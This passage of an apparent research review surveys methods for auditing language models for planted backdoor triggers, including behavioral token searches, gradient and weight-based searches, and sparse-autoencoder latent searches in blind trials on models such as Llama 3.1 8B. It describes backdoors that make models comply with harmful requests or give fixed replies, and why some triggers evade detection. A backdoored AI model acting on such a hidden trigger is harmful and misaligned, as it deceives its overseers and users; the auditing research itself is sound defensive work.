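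In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared behavioral testing with searches that use the model's internals, but none of these searches used SAEs. They planted triggers in six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and some of the triggers made the model comply with harmful requests. To test behavior, they added one candidate trigger at a time to a set of prompts and measured how often the behavior followed. The candidates were a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. For most models, the planted trigger was among the most effective candidates, but many other tokens also worked because the fine-tuning had made the models easier to manipulate in general.

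Two gradient-based searches found strings that produced the behavior but never found the planted trigger itself. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing requests, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. *ToxScreen* (2026), a related paper, reports that directions in the models' activations did not reveal the triggers, because the direction for a backdoor often differed from the direction for the behavior it causes.

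Hughes and colleagues also argue that an auditor can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. A model has many harmless patterns that work like triggers, such as a request to answer in Spanish, so a search for any trigger would find far too many. This is a serious objection to reading through a dictionary looking for anything odd. It is weaker when the trigger is a strange phrase, which stands out from ordinary instructions even before anyone knows its effect.

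In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe a small blind trial with a public SAE trained without the backdoor. One researcher trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt mentioned astrology in prophetic-sounding language. A second researcher, who knew only the reply, searched for a combination of latents that would produce it. The resulting list included latents for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with several unrelated ones. The second researcher identified the trigger by testing prompts that combined these themes.

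The method also worked on a model that gave its fixed reply only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. This is encouraging for triggers that combine common concepts in a rare way, since the dictionary needs latents only for the individual concepts. But the fixed replies may have made these backdoors unusually easy to trace. The researchers couldn't recover a latent for peanuts in a model that had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas.

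The Jane Street contest also allowed both kinds of search for the same triggers, but the results reported in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* don't show which tools the successful contestants used.
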